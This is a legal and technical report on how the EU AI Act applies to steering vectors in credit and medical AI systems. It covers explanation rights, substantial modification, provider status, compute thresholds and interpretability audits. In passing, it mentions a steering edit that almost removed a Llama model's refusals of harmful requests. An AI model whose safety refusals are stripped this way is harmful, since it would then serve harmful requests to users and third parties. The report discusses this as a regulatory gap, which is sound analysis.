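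Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain harmful decisions. A refused borrower can ask the bank to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers Annex III uses such as credit scoring, but not medical devices. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, as data protection law does for some automated decisions under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling. Article 86 can cover a decision that a loan officer made using the system's output. Its text doesn't require the bank to describe activations, and ablation results would be useful only as evidence for an explanation in ordinary language.

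The Omnibus also helps firms that want to correct bias. Steering against ethnic bias requires ethnicity labels, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Lawmakers have extended this permission to firms that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI. The processing must be strictly necessary, so a firm would probably have to show that less sensitive data wouldn't work.

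### When a change creates a new system

A provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting a high-risk system on the market. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a later change is a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee or plan for it, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment.

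This burden is lighter for a credit model because the Act lets providers of credit and insurance systems assess themselves, whereas a device maker usually needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, firms also needn't repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect.

Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. It applies to systems that "continue to learn" after release, such as a model that updates itself from users' feedback. A steered model with fixed weights doesn't learn, so the exemption may not cover it. The provider can probably get the same result anyway, because the Act's definition of "substantial modification" excludes planned changes. For example, a vendor could state in its first assessment that it may raise the steering coefficient from 4 to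 6 and list the tests the new setting must pass, much as a US device maker would in a change control plan.

Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to write the original risk assessment. Changes must stay within the limits of that assessment, so a vendor that included every coefficient from −10 to 10 would need evidence for the whole range.

### When a firm becomes the provider

A bank that buys a credit scorer is normally a deployer, the Act's term for a firm that uses a system, and has fewer duties than the provider. Under Article 25, the bank becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, on the blog datalawgy, lists the same three cases.

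The bank could take the second route by steering a vendor's credit model, and would then be responsible for the documentation and the new assessment. The original vendor must supply information and reasonable technical access. A bank that builds its own credit scorer on an open-weight model is already the provider, so steering doesn't change its role, though it may still require a new assessment.

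The third route matters for general assistants. Schnurr describes a company that licenses one for all its staff, some of whom use it to summarise and compare job candidates. It is unclear whether this use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The same question would arise if a bank's loan officers used an assistant to compare borrowers. If the bank had also amplified a feature labelled "credit risk" for those officers, it would find it harder to argue that it never intended the assistant for credit decisions.

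### A test based on computing power

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. A company that modifies one can become the provider of a new model, with duties that include documentation and a copyright policy. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which PYMNTS quotes, limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

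To make that easier to judge, the Commission's guidelines say the company is likely to become a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Companies often can't find out the original figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that they can then use fixed thresholds. These are a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

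Steering comes nowhere near either threshold. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. Suppose an engineer builds a vector for a model with 8 billion weights from 400 prompts of 250 tokens each:

2 × 8 billion × 100,000 = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations

The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, or 20 million times as much. Ordinary fine-tuning also falls below it. Training the same model for three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the threshold is more than 400,000 times that.

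The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, a steering edit almost eliminated one Llama model's refusals of harmful requests. A similar edit to a much more powerful model might significantly change its systemic risk with almost no computing power. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the one-third threshold is only an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could still treat such an edit as significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter, stating that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed the threshold.

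This gap matters less than it might seem for banks and insurers, because the high-risk rules for credit and insurance systems contain no computing threshold. A bank that steers its credit scorer can't avoid those rules by arguing that it used little computing.

### Is a steering vector a substantial modification?

Schnurr's paper suggests criteria that would often cover steering, although it doesn't discuss the technique. Under these criteria, a change is likely to affect compliance if it significantly alters how well the system does its job, or alters properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability. Firms use steering to alter behaviour, and its side effects can change all of these. The paper's list of changes that might matter also includes revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, new safety thresholds and "unlearning interventions", which make a model lose something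 it learned. Like steering, several of these need little or no retraining.

In one of Schnurr's examples, a company's HR department uses the vendor's own settings to change how a hiring system weights its scores and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr leaves open whether it counts as a substantial modification. A bank that moves a vendor's steering slider is in much the same position.

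The main argument against treating steering as a substantial modification is proportionality. Developers update AI systems constantly, and if every adjustment required a new assessment, some firms would leave known faults in place. Schnurr recommends keeping routine updates outside the rule for this reason. The paper was published by CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft. They gave the paper's series support or input, although the centre says they bear no responsibility for its contents. The argument is still persuasive, because if a vector and a revised prompt produced the same answers, it would be odd to require a new assessment for only one of them.

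Read literally, the Act's definition of a substantial modification could include an improvement. For example, a vector that halves a credit model's racial gap affects the system's compliance, because bias is among the risks the Act covers. But the concept comes from the EU's general product guide, where the criterion is whether the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Under that criterion, a tested correction with no harmful side effects wouldn't be substantial.

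The most workable approach is to compare the steered system with the limits in its original assessment. In an invented example, a vendor tests its credit model on past borrowers who repaid their loans, and the model wrongly refuses 4% of them. The assessment sets a limit of 5% overall, and no age group's rate may be more than 1 percentage point above the overall rate. A bank then adds a steering vector to make the model more cautious. Wrong refusals rise to 4.3% overall but to 7% for borrowers under 25, which breaks the age limit, so the bank should treat the edit as a substantial modification. With half the coefficient, the rates are 4.1% overall and 4.6% for borrowers under 25, which are within both limits.

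The bank should make this comparison against the version that passed the original assessment, not last week's version. Otherwise an engineer could raise the coefficient by 0.1 every week without any single change looking important. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether small updates have added up to a substantial one, but warns that this would create more work for firms.

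Even an edit that looks harmless can cause problems in another system. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one model rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set how sensitive its alarms are on the ward afterwards. If the first model's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, the second may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Steering the first model to give lower risk ratings could have the same effect and delay an alarm for a deteriorating patient.

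In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and it doesn't appear to have published them since. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, address which systems are high-risk but don't cover substantial modification.

### A proposal to audit financial models from the inside

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, propose an audit for high-risk financial AI under the Act. An auditor would train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the model's features, ablate them to see whether the output changes, and measure how the model's internal timing responds to market conditions. Where relevant, the auditor would also measure how far each feature mixes several conditions. The researchers argue that this would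 reveal much more than standard methods such as Shapley values, which relate inputs to outputs.

Their own experiment shows how such audits can mislead. They trained a small model on about 21 years of data on large US companies to predict five-day share returns. In an earlier version of the study, SAE features identified whether the market was rising, falling or moving sideways with a perfect score of 1.00, because the researchers had defined those conditions using some of the model's input data and had also trained the model to recognise them. Once they fixed both problems, the score fell to 0.398. A simple regression on the raw inputs scored 0.435, and features from an untrained model scored 0.364.

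The ablations also supported only a limited conclusion. Removing the active features in the last layer raised the model's squared error by 0.122, compared with 0.00002 for removing the same number of random features. This shows that the active features feed into the output, but it can't show that they help the model predict returns, because the model did no better than guessing the average return. Roy and colleagues write that their interventions "license only connectivity conclusions". The comparison with random features is also weaker than it looks, since only 67 features in that layer were ever active and most of the random ones were probably at zero already.

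A bank could make the same mistake with a credit model. Suppose it labels borrowers "high-risk" when their debts exceed 40% of their income, and gives the model both debt and income. A feature that matches the label perfectly may only encode the ratio between them. Roy and colleagues' original results had passed common checks, including tests on later periods and tests with random labels. An auditor should therefore also ask for labels that don't come from the model's inputs and for a comparison with an untrained model.

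Jeong (2026), an AI practitioner at Korea Post Financial, argues in *Built In, Not Bolted On* that regulators "are not auditing neural weights; they are auditing systemic domain outcomes." For example, a model that screens credit card applications faces strict rules whether it is a simple decision tree or a deep network. Jeong would also rather build controls into a model's design than add them afterwards, which would count against steering as a permanent fix.

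Jeong is right about classification, and the Act doesn't require an SAE or an ablation. But it regulates more than outcomes. Providers must document a system's logic and design choices, and the notified body that assesses a medical device can ask for access to the trained model and its relevant parameters if other ways of checking compliance have failed. If the maker steers the device's model, that request would probably include the steering vector. Providers of credit systems assess their own compliance, so an outsider would probably examine a vector only if a supervisor opened an investigation.
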